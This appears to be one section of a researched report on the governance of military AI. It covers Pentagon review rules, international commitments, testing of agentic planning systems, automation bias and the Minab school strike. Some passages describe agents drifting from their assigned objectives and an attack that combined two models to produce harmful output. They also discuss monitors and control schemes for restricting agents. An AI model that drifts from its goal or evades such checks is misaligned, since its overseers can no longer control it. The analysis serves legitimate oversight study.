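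The committee's rule on planning attacks would matter most for command systems, because it would extend the directive's standard to software that isn't a weapon. A planning agent would have to leave room for human judgment even if people fired every weapon. NOTUS points out that the text doesn't explain what this judgment would involve, so Congress would make the standard harder to repeal but leave the Pentagon to interpret it.

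Congress can also stop the Pentagon from weakening a standard by tying the law to an old version of it. S. 4697, a bill before the U.S. Congress, defines the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy as the 2022 document in effect on 1 January 2025. If a defense secretary rewrote the strategy, the bill would still refer to the 2022 version. The disadvantage is that a useful improvement would also need a new law.

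The Senate committee reported its bill on 16 June, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covered the AI provisions the following month. The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiators had agreed on. *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026) describes that text as an attempt to rein in Hegseth in several areas.

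The negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. Many of those weapons would be exempt from senior review, so common standards could be useful. As of 9 December, the bill wasn't law. The committee's June language on human judgment will have legal force only if it is in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

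### Are reviews rare and easy to avoid?

Critics suspect that very few weapons go through senior review, and the Pentagon has made this hard to check. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed, were under review or would be reviewed. Annual reports to Congress should by now give lawmakers a clearer picture, but the public still has no count of the weapons reviewed.

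A low number of reviews wouldn't settle much, because it could have several causes. Most of today's weapons are semi-autonomous or defensive, and so don't need the review. Some engineers may also keep an operator in charge of selecting targets to avoid review. In that case, the review has worked as a deterrent if the operator makes a real choice, but the service has only avoided scrutiny if the operator approves whatever appears on the screen.

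The more useful records are those for weapons exempted from the review. The directive calls for each exemption decision to be documented before development and again before fielding. Congress could ask for a sample of these records and for data on how often operators reject a target. An operator who rejects none out of 1,000 may have an excellent system or may not be checking the targets it proposes.

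The complaint about waivers is partly right. A deputy secretary can grant one alone, and an official who would otherwise have had to conduct the review can request it. Congress will now hear about each waiver, which should discourage frivolous ones, but it can't veto any. A secretary who dislikes the review can also rewrite the directive.

People also disagree about whether the 2023 revision made approval easier. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought it seemed designed to bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal. Horowitz, whose office received the requests for review, told Breaking Defense that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive didn't prohibit any particular weapon. Advocates and experts gave Breaking Defense a similar account. The text had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and the new working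 group but no major new limits.

These descriptions are compatible. If program managers had been avoiding autonomous weapons because they found the old rules confusing, a flowchart could lead to more of these weapons without lowering any standard. Whether that is good depends on how well the officials do the review, which requires expert staff.

In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anybody would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that helps to teach the guidelines had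 filled only three of its 10 authorised positions.

Ten officials can't represent 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The tenets come from a memo and aren't binding. But the senior review depends on some of the same work, since its members have to verify that an AI weapon fits the department's ethical principles and that somebody will monitor it. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations to clarify the oversight office's responsibilities and deal with the staff shortage, but it hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

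Hegseth counters that the reviews may do more harm than they prevent. In a January speech that NPR quotes, he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That could be true of a counter-drone gun at a base under attack, but it is less convincing for a target-ranking program, where a month of checks might prevent the same mistake at every headquarters that uses it.

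### Legal reviews and other countries' rules

Other governments approve military AI through different routes, and some of these reach further into software than the American directive. The table compares them with the main international commitments:

| Rule | Status | Does it cover target-ranking software? | Does it reach objectives and constraints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Not by itself | Yes for weapons, but without ratios |
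| Article 36 reviews | Treaty duty | Disputed | Only where a setting could make use unlawful |
| UK's JSP 936 | Defence policy | Yes | Yes, through assessments of each project's risks |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Yes | Only in general terms |
| China's 2022 proposal | Negotiating position | No | No |
| Political Declaration | Political commitment | Yes | Partly, by calling for well-defined uses |
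| REAIM documents | Political commitment | Yes | Only in general terms |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons | Draft | No | Yes for weapons, mainly through constraints |

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires a state to determine whether using any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of weapons, including modified ones.

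Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software is a means or method of warfare. Some say it is, because a program that chooses who appears on a strike list affects the lawfulness of attacks at least as much as the choice of bomb does. Others say it isn't, because the program only informs a commander, who must obey the law anyway. A state can avoid the dispute by reviewing such software voluntarily.

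Even a thorough legal review would leave most policy choices open. A lawyer should reject a threshold for flagging targets if it produced so many wrong flags that attacks became indiscriminate. But a lawyer has no basis for choosing between two lawful thresholds when one flags 40 more civilian vehicles than the other. Reviews also examine a system at one moment, and a later update can change what it does. States don't have to publish the results, so outsiders can't easily tell how many states conduct reviews.

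Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, applies to AI throughout defence. It would cover a British planning agent, although Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover an American one. It requires project teams to assess ethical risks and defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. This approach suits decision support better because it is based on a project's risk, whether or not the project counts as a weapon. But it can be harder to tell when a team has done enough, since the policy covers everything from maintenance software to targeting.

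NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Each member applies them through its own procedures. This common vocabulary helps allies when, for example, a Danish commander receives a target from American software, but the commander can't learn the software's error rate from the principles.

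China's internal approval rules are largely secret, so its public statements are the main evidence. Its 2022 proposal at the UN would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which are lethal, need no human intervention at any stage, can't be switched off, have indiscriminate effects and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, an off switch would exempt it from the ban. Few militaries would want a weapon without one, so China could accept the ban and give up very little. China is also a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it.

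### International commitments

The United States proposed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and launched it with other states that November. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service, but China and Russia had not. The declaration calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, for uses to be explicit and well defined, and for people to be able to deactivate systems that behave unexpectedly. A state that took the call for well-defined uses seriously would have to write down what its targeting software is for, which is a start on defining the software's objective function. But no one inspects compliance, and a state can withdraw its support without legal consequences.

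The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits cover decision support as well as weapons. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, where the United States and China, the two largest military AI powers, both supported a call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and both the United States and China declined. The documents became more specific over these three years but lost the support of both countries.

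Talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons are the main attempt at binding rules. They began informally in 2014 and became formal in 2017. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The US government opposes a ban, arguing that automatic targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This could be true of a well-tested weapon used in a suitable place.

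The negotiators work by consensus, so a single country can block a text. Their mandate was to draft the elements of a possible instrument in time for the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. In late 2025 a large majority at the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution urging them to finish, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Supporters of a treaty could take it to the General Assembly, where they would need only a majority, or negotiate one among themselves. The states with the most advanced weapons might then refuse to join.

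The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. It would have states limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. A careful captain would set much the same limits when granting a system autonomy, and engineers could write most of them as hard constraints. But the draft covers only systems that identify or select targets and engage them without an operator's intervention. It would not cover Lavender, because an officer approved each strike.

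## Testing before fielding and checking in service

Every approval rule, including the Pentagon's, depends on predicting how a system will behave once troops use it. Those predictions rest mainly on tests, which cover only a fraction of the conditions a system may face in war. To justify predicting wartime behavior from test results, engineers build an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

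### Claims, evidence and argument

Suppose an agent recommends how to move units in a theatre of war. Its commander forbids any move that leaves the main attack without a screening force, the troops who watch for the enemy ahead of it. The claim in the assurance case is that the agent will respect this limit throughout the coming campaign, and the evidence is that it did so in 300 exercises. Richard and colleagues are most concerned with the argument for why the exercises are a good guide to the campaign. If units in the exercises reported on time but real units report late or not at all, the test results are still accurate, but they support the claim much less.

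Testing, evaluation and the decision to field are separate jobs. Testers produce data under stated conditions. Evaluators judge the data against stated criteria, such as no more than one violation in 1,000 recommendations. An official, usually outside the test organisation, then weighs that judgment against cost, schedule and military need. The official may reasonably accept a flawed program if the alternative is a base with no missile defence, but only if the evaluators haven't understated its flaws.

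### What testers take for granted

Richard and colleagues examined whether current methods can support such arguments for agents. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO defence bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices, ranging from checks on single components to monitoring after deployment. They then worked out what each method assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions in four clusters and argue that agents weaken all eight.

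| Cluster | What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | It puts together new actions as it works |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | It chooses its own sources |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and databases are fixed | Developers can add tools and subagents after certification |
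| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | A small early difference carries through every later step |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes how it behaves |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | It reorders its own priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text that no specification covers |
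| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it | It is opaque, fast and changeable |

In one of their command scenarios, an agent like the one above proposes transferring a maintenance unit between support areas and, separately, removing the screening unit an hour before the main attack. A standard testing method groups similar cases and examines one from each group. Both moves reassign a unit, so a tester might check only the maintenance transfer and never examine the dangerous move.

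Testers could fix this case by putting screening units in their own group, but only if they thought to do so. With 40 units, 12 tasks and 24 possible starting hours, there are 11,520 single moves and more than 60 million pairs of moves. Some moves are dangerous only in combination, for instance when two units are each other's replacements and both are moved.

Some experimental evidence counts against composability. Richard and colleagues cite an attack in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt combined two language models. Each model complied with less than 3% of harmful requests on its own, but combining them produced harmful output 43% of the time. The models weren't working as a planning team, so the figure doesn't apply to a headquarters, but the attack shows that two separately tested models can be unsafe together.

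Richard and colleagues did not test any agents. They read only public documents, so classified programmes or the informal habits of experienced testers may already fill some of the gaps. The review is therefore stronger evidence that published methods don't justify confidence in agents than that any particular agent is unsafe.

### Drifting objectives and ageing evidence

Agents break a goal into smaller goals and revise these as they go. Suppose the allocation agent recommends moving the screening unit to guard a fuel depot. It may be responding to a new report of raiders near the depot, and the commander might approve. Or it may have gradually begun to treat keeping fuel moving as the purpose of the whole operation. This departure from the assigned goal is called objective drift. The recommendation looks the same in both cases. Arike and colleagues, cited by Richard and colleagues, found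 that agents can drift under pressure from their environment and over long contexts. Researchers have proposed several measures of drift, but testers have no standard way to distinguish it from sensible adaptation.

Replays are a partial check. If the log recorded everything the agent received, testers can rebuild the situation, remove the report about raiders and run the agent again. They need several runs, because an agent can give different answers to the same inputs. If it moves the screening unit just as often without the report, the report wasn't the reason for the move.

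Memory causes a related problem even when the objective is stable. In another of the scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the ships, aircraft and submarines around a naval task group, so that each new watch inherits an up-to-date view. The agent passes on its observations and inferences without marking which is which. For example, on Monday it might infer from a contact's slow speed that it is a fishing boat. By Thursday, officers would have been inheriting that label for three days, and the agent would have stopped asking aircraft to check it.

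Nobody has changed the software, so the records still show the version that passed its tests, and nothing prompts a new test. But the agent now behaves differently than it did in testing, when its memory was empty or much smaller. Wiping the memory at every change of watch would keep the agent closer to the tested one, but the officers would lose the continuity they wanted from it. A better answer is to test the agent with a day's, a week's and a month's worth of memories, and to treat the results as valid only up to the largest memory tested.

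### What 300 clean trials can prove

Even a perfectly stable system is hard to clear of rare failures. Let $p$ be the chance that any one recommendation breaks a limit. If trials are independent, the chance of no violations in 300 of them is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest $p$ that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

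Evaluators can thus be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. If the agent makes 1,000 recommendations a day, they haven't excluded up to 10 violations a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero. A handy approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of clean trials, which shows how quickly the work grows:

| Violation rate to exclude | At 1,000 recommendations a day | Clean trials needed |
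|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 a day | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 a day | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 1 a month | About 90,000 |
| 1 in 365,000 | 1 a year | About 1.1 million |

A single violation in the 300 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

Real trials are seldom independent. A test team might write 30 scenarios and run each ten times. If the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 300 runs count as only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to 9.5%, or 95 violations a day. Memory also makes trials less independent, because what the agent learned in the first 199 can affect the 200th. Testers can wipe the memory between trials to make them more independent, but then they are testing an agent with an empty memory, and troops will use one that has been running for weeks.

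Trials are also seldom representative. Suppose the tests left out forged enemy reports, which appear in 1% of real cases, and the agent breaks the limit in half of those cases. That comes to 5 violations a day, and a million more trials without forgeries wouldn't reveal any of them. An enemy who finds a forgery that works will use it again, so violations may arrive in bunches.

Testers can respond by deliberately looking for failures. A team that uses its 300 trials to test forged reports and missing data will probably find more faults than one that samples ordinary days. However, that team can no longer use the simple calculation of the failure rate, because its trials don't represent ordinary days. Both kinds of test are useful, but evaluators shouldn't combine their results into one rate.

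### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim about how a whole agentic system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims, which evidence could support as methods mature:

| Claim | Promising methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is acceptable for one stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a declared set of conditions, as for self-driving cars | War is harder to describe in advance than roads and weather |
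| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good-looking answer | Review of each step and tool call | Labelling steps is expensive |
| Software checks high-consequence actions before they happen | A checker between the agent and its tools | It needs exact rules |
| Testers can tell changed behaviour from normal variation | Many repeated runs to set a baseline | A good average can hide local failures |
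| They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was warranted | Logs, replays and altered memories | Logs show what was involved, which may not be the cause |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on bad information, in time | Links from each item to whatever used it | Copies keep causing harm until they update |
| Results for the parts hold for the whole, or differ in known ways | Tests and simulated attacks on the full assembly | Each added agent multiplies the combinations |
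| Testers can observe and describe the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages, structured handovers | Handover standards are still emerging |
| They can trace a team's failure to its origin | Planted faults | Checks at handovers miss well-formed but wrong content |
| They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team | Monitoring for changed behaviour | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

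Current methods help most with exactly defined limits. If staff record which unit is screening the attack and until when, a small program can reject any attempt to move that unit before then. Testers can examine the program, which is much simpler than the agent, but they still need to check that the staff's record is right and that the agent can't bypass the program. An instruction such as "Don't weaken the attack" is too vague to enforce this way. Testers can also set baselines for normal variation now, mostly by running the same task many times.

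Claims are harder to test when someone must judge long chains of reasoning. Language models can do this cheaply, but Lù and colleagues found that none of those they examined judged agents well on every type of task. Khalifa and colleagues found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, with its actions unchanged, could raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend such judges for sorting through results but not for certification. Correction and emergence have the least support. Many of the methods in the table come from recent preprints, and nobody has tried them in a command setting.

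A planning agent can satisfy every written claim and still fail in a way that nobody thought of, so an official might object that ten narrow claims aren't enough to base a decision on. Richard and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will remain, and would give it a named owner and an expiry date. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the risk again when that date arrives, though this doesn't by itself make the agent safer.

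### Changes after fielding

Some evidence can come only from real use, so Richard and colleagues treat the decision to field as one that officials keep making. That means knowing which system they are deciding about. Version control has to cover the model, the system prompt, the tools, the thresholds and penalty weights, and a dated copy of the memory. A sensible division of approvals might look like this:

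| Change | Who approves it | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on a map | Programme office | The display |
| Penalty weight moved within its permitted range | Commander | Past cases, to see which choices change |
| Penalty weight moved outside that range | The official who set the range | Past cases and the legal review |
| New tool or subagent | Programme office, with the commander who will use it | The assembled system |
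| New model | Whoever accepted the original risk | Every claim that depends on the model |

Small edits can matter more than large ones. In the earlier comparison of three strike plans, lowering the penalty weight from 1 to 0.4 makes the program pick a plan with an expected civilian harm of 12 instead of 4. A new model may change thousands of answers slightly and none of them seriously, but nobody can know that before testing it. Medical regulators offer a useful shortcut by approving a plan for a limited range of changes in advance.

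The Pentagon has tightened some controls through an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. Development teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and Pentagon bodies must monitor performance benchmarks while an AI capability is in operation. The approval rule applies to code that AI writes, so a person who changes a penalty weight by hand may not need similar approval.

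Pressure to field new models quickly leaves less time for testing. The January strategy that ordered "any lawful use" clauses also requires officials to arrange for the newest models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and the Department of War (2026) makes this a primary criterion for buying models. Ruling out a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher takes about 3,000 trials without a violation. If a person needs an hour to judge each trial, testing one limit on one system would take 19 people a month of full-time work. Automatic checks would greatly reduce this work for exactly defined limits, but much less for others.

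The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that such barriers are "now treated as operational risks". Delay does carry risks, because old software has faults too and troops may go without a useful tool during testing. The strategy's plan to collect feedback from operators within days could also supply some of the evidence that only real use can provide. But the strategy measures success by speed of deployment, usage and effect on the mission, and a popular agent that breaks a limit once a day could score well on all three. These measures will mostly determine which projects keep their money.

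### Logs, expiry dates and withdrawal

To investigate a violation, staff need a log of what the agent read, which memories it used, which tools it called and what those tools returned. The agent should record the source of each memory when storing it, because nobody can reliably add the source later. Developers seldom build this in now. With such records, officers on watch on Thursday could see that the label "fishing boat" was a guess made on Monday.

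Incident reports let other units learn from one unit's logs. If three headquarters use the same agent and one catches it moving a screening force, the other two should hear about it that day. Reports should include violations that the checker blocked, since these show what the agent would have done without the checker. Staff also need to know how many recommendations the agent made, because five incidents in 500 are far more worrying than five in 50,000.

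Expiry dates on approvals deal with changes that nobody declares. An approval might lapse after 90 days, or earlier if the theatre changes, the agent's memory grows beyond what the tests covered or its behaviour leaves the normal range. Staff can check the agent's behaviour by giving a frozen copy of the approved system a sample of live inputs and comparing its answers with those of the fielded agent. Somebody should look at any difference, though it doesn't prove that the fielded agent is wrong, as the agent may have learned something useful.

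The hard part is choosing how much change should trigger action. Suppose the checker normally blocks two of the agent's actions a day, and the commander restricts the agent after any day with six or more. If the blocked actions are independent, chance alone will trigger the restriction about once every 60 days. If the underlying rate doubles to four a day, the restriction will take almost five days on average to trigger. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms. Richard and colleagues call choosing such thresholds a main unsolved problem.

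Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes automatically restricting an agent as people's control over it weakens. Software would continuously score that control, for instance by checking whether the agent's behaviour changes when people correct it. As the score fell, controls outside the agent would move it step by step from normal operation to a safe state with no autonomous action. This is attractive because commanders could reduce autonomy without switching everything off. But Sahoo illustrates the scheme only with an invented mission and acknowledges that the measures still need calibration. It would also add to operators' work, and an enemy could lower the score to disable the agents.

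An order withdrawing autonomy also takes time to take effect. An agent that makes 1,000 recommendations a day will make another 250 if the order takes six hours to reach its copies. Deleting false information is harder. If a vessel labelled as a fishing boat turns out to be a warship, an officer can correct the entry on one ship, but the old label may survive in summaries, in subagents' memories and in a plan that sends a tanker past the warship. Staff therefore have to trace and recall everything based on the error, and stop the agent from acting on it in the meantime.

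### Fewer people to check the tests

The American armed services run most of their own weapons tests, and a Pentagon office called Operational Test and Evaluation oversees them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Former officials told Defense One that the cut might weaken the office's second opinions but might not reduce safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025).

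GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's operational testing office went from 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025 to 30 in June, then back up to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

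These staff stand to gain from a bigger office, but the auditors also found that faster fielding could outpace oversight (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). Staff worry that the services could avoid some tests by using faster acquisition routes, which are becoming more common.

Outsiders can now see less as well. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called them a "costly and reckless decision" in a letter published that month (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

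Losing independent review may matter more for AI agents than for missiles. An agent's assurance case is weak where it argues that the tests resemble real use, and the programme office that writes this argument also has a schedule to meet. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the office that oversees responsible AI was also short of staff and had 378 reported uses of AI to cover in February.

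However, committee versions of the 2026 defence act called for teams to manage and assess AI models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Hegseth's strategy also funds Ender's Foundry, a project to speed up AI-enabled simulation. If testers can use it, running 90,000 trials might become practical, though someone independent would still have to judge how closely the simulation resembles real war.

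## Making human approval effective

Tests miss some faults, and the officer who approves each action is then the last person who can catch them. But that approval may not be an effective safeguard. A good check is to ask whether the officer would have refused if the target had been wrong. An officer who would have approved it anyway hasn't made a decision, because the software's choice would have gone through whether or not it was correct.

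An officer needs five things to have a fair chance of refusing a bad target. Each could be missing when software flags a farm lorry as a launcher:

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Time | The next nomination arrives before the officer has opened the video |
| Independent information | The officer sees only the label and the image that produced it |
| Competence | Nobody told the officer that the software confuses lorries with launchers |
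| Power to refuse | The officer can delay the strike, but only a distant headquarters can cancel it |
| No penalty for refusing | Superiors rate the officer by targets approved per shift |

More of one condition doesn't make up for lacking another. An officer with an hour to spare will still approve the lorry if every screen shows the same label. A headquarters needs only one sentence to grant the power to refuse, but the penalty for refusing is harder to remove because it may be only a superior's impatience.

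### Ninety seconds

Suppose software sends 80 nominations an hour to two officers, who split them evenly. Each officer has 3,600 ÷ 40 = 90 seconds per nomination, or 75 seconds with a ten-minute break every hour. If eight of an officer's 40 nominations are hard cases that each take a five-minute call to a lawyer or analyst, the officer has 37.5 seconds for each of the other 32, even without a break.

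In general, if $n$ officers spend a share $u$ of their time reviewing $r$ nominations an hour, the seconds available for each are

$$t = \frac{3600\,u\,n}{r}.$$

Now suppose a proper check takes six minutes, because the officer has to open recent imagery, look for civilians and search for anything that contradicts the label. Two officers working without a break can check 20 nominations an hour. Checking all 80 would take eight officers, or ten if each gets the ten-minute break. The headquarters could instead slow the software to 20 nominations an hour.

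If it does neither, 60 nominations an hour go without a proper check, and the system's real autonomy depends on whether they expire or are approved anyway. If they expire, people are still deciding what to attack. If the officers approve them to clear the queue, the software is choosing 60 targets an hour, even if it was authorised as a decision-support system. Whoever sets the staffing or the pace can therefore raise a system's autonomy without meaning to. At the 20 seconds per target reported for Lavender, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour.

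### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, affects even people who can see the correct information. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of events. Students with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

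The largest study in a security setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make some officers worse at judging AI advice. But the participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the overall pattern is more useful than the exact size of the bias.

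In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested people on a task resembling a strike decision. Participants looked at briefly displayed images, judged whether each showed enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants usually reversed their decisions when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The images were hard to read, which would make people more likely to accept almost any second opinion.

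Language models give fluent reasons for their advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such advice on 44 doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with a model's advice available. Doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9%, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. The sample was small and diagnosis differs from targeting, but a staff officer reading an agent's summary is in a similar position.

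People can also become worse at catching software's errors as those errors become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An officer whose software is wrong once in 100 nominations may be much more likely to miss any given error than one whose software is often wrong.

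Most of these participants were students or civilians. Soldiers have more practice identifying targets, but also more practice trusting their equipment and following procedures, so it isn't obvious which way their results would differ.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Soldiers did face this problem in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to respond. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry attributed the shootdown to causes including overly broad classification criteria, a probable failure of the Tornado's identification signal, and the battery's lack of the communications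 equipment needed to see the wider air picture. The battery's crew had trained to react quickly to generic threats more than to recognise false alarms.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that the battery was tracking a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Its launchers were on standby, but its firing mode was automatic. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready, apparently without intending to fire yet, and the system fired.

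The Defense Science Board's 2005 review blamed poor identification equipment, a weak shared picture of the air and an operating philosophy designed for heavy missile attacks. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If each sortie had passed a Patriot radar once and the software had mistaken 1 in 1,000 for a missile, there would have been 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so the label "missile" would have been wrong 82% of the time. A crew that knew this would want strong confirmation before firing. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

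### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southeastern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Crootof (2026) gives a toll of at least 175, mainly schoolgirls.

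The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved, but it had released no results by July, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility five months after the strike. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

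Those officials mostly agree about the data. The New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault. Two people, one of them a US official, gave the Washington Post a similar account (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Futurism, citing the Times, reports that officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the LA Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database.

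The role of AI is much less clear. Senior officials have said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System in the campaign as a whole, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports. Three accounts concern the school itself:

- In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human analysts. The compound had probably been on a target list that Central Command maintains and the United States has compiled over decades.
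- The Times reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. Officials told the newspaper that the bombing was ultimately human error in any case.
- By October, Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision.

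These accounts could all be true. People may have put the wrong label in the database years ago, Maven may have recommended the entry, and an officer may then have approved it. But Petraeus was stating a belief, and only the Pentagon's records can show whether that happened.

Officers probably had more than 90 seconds to decide on the Minab strike. Albergotti writes that people usually review planned targets again 24 to 48 hours before an attack and can request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Nobody has established publicly whether they requested one for Minab. New walls and a separate entrance were visible from above, and Iranian business listings included the school. If reviewers followed the usual procedure, they had time and the power to object but lacked independent information that was easy to find.

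Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information. That depends on which sources people connect it to, since a program that read only the official database would have repeated the mistake faster. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, which suggests it reached a conclusion similar to Albergotti's.

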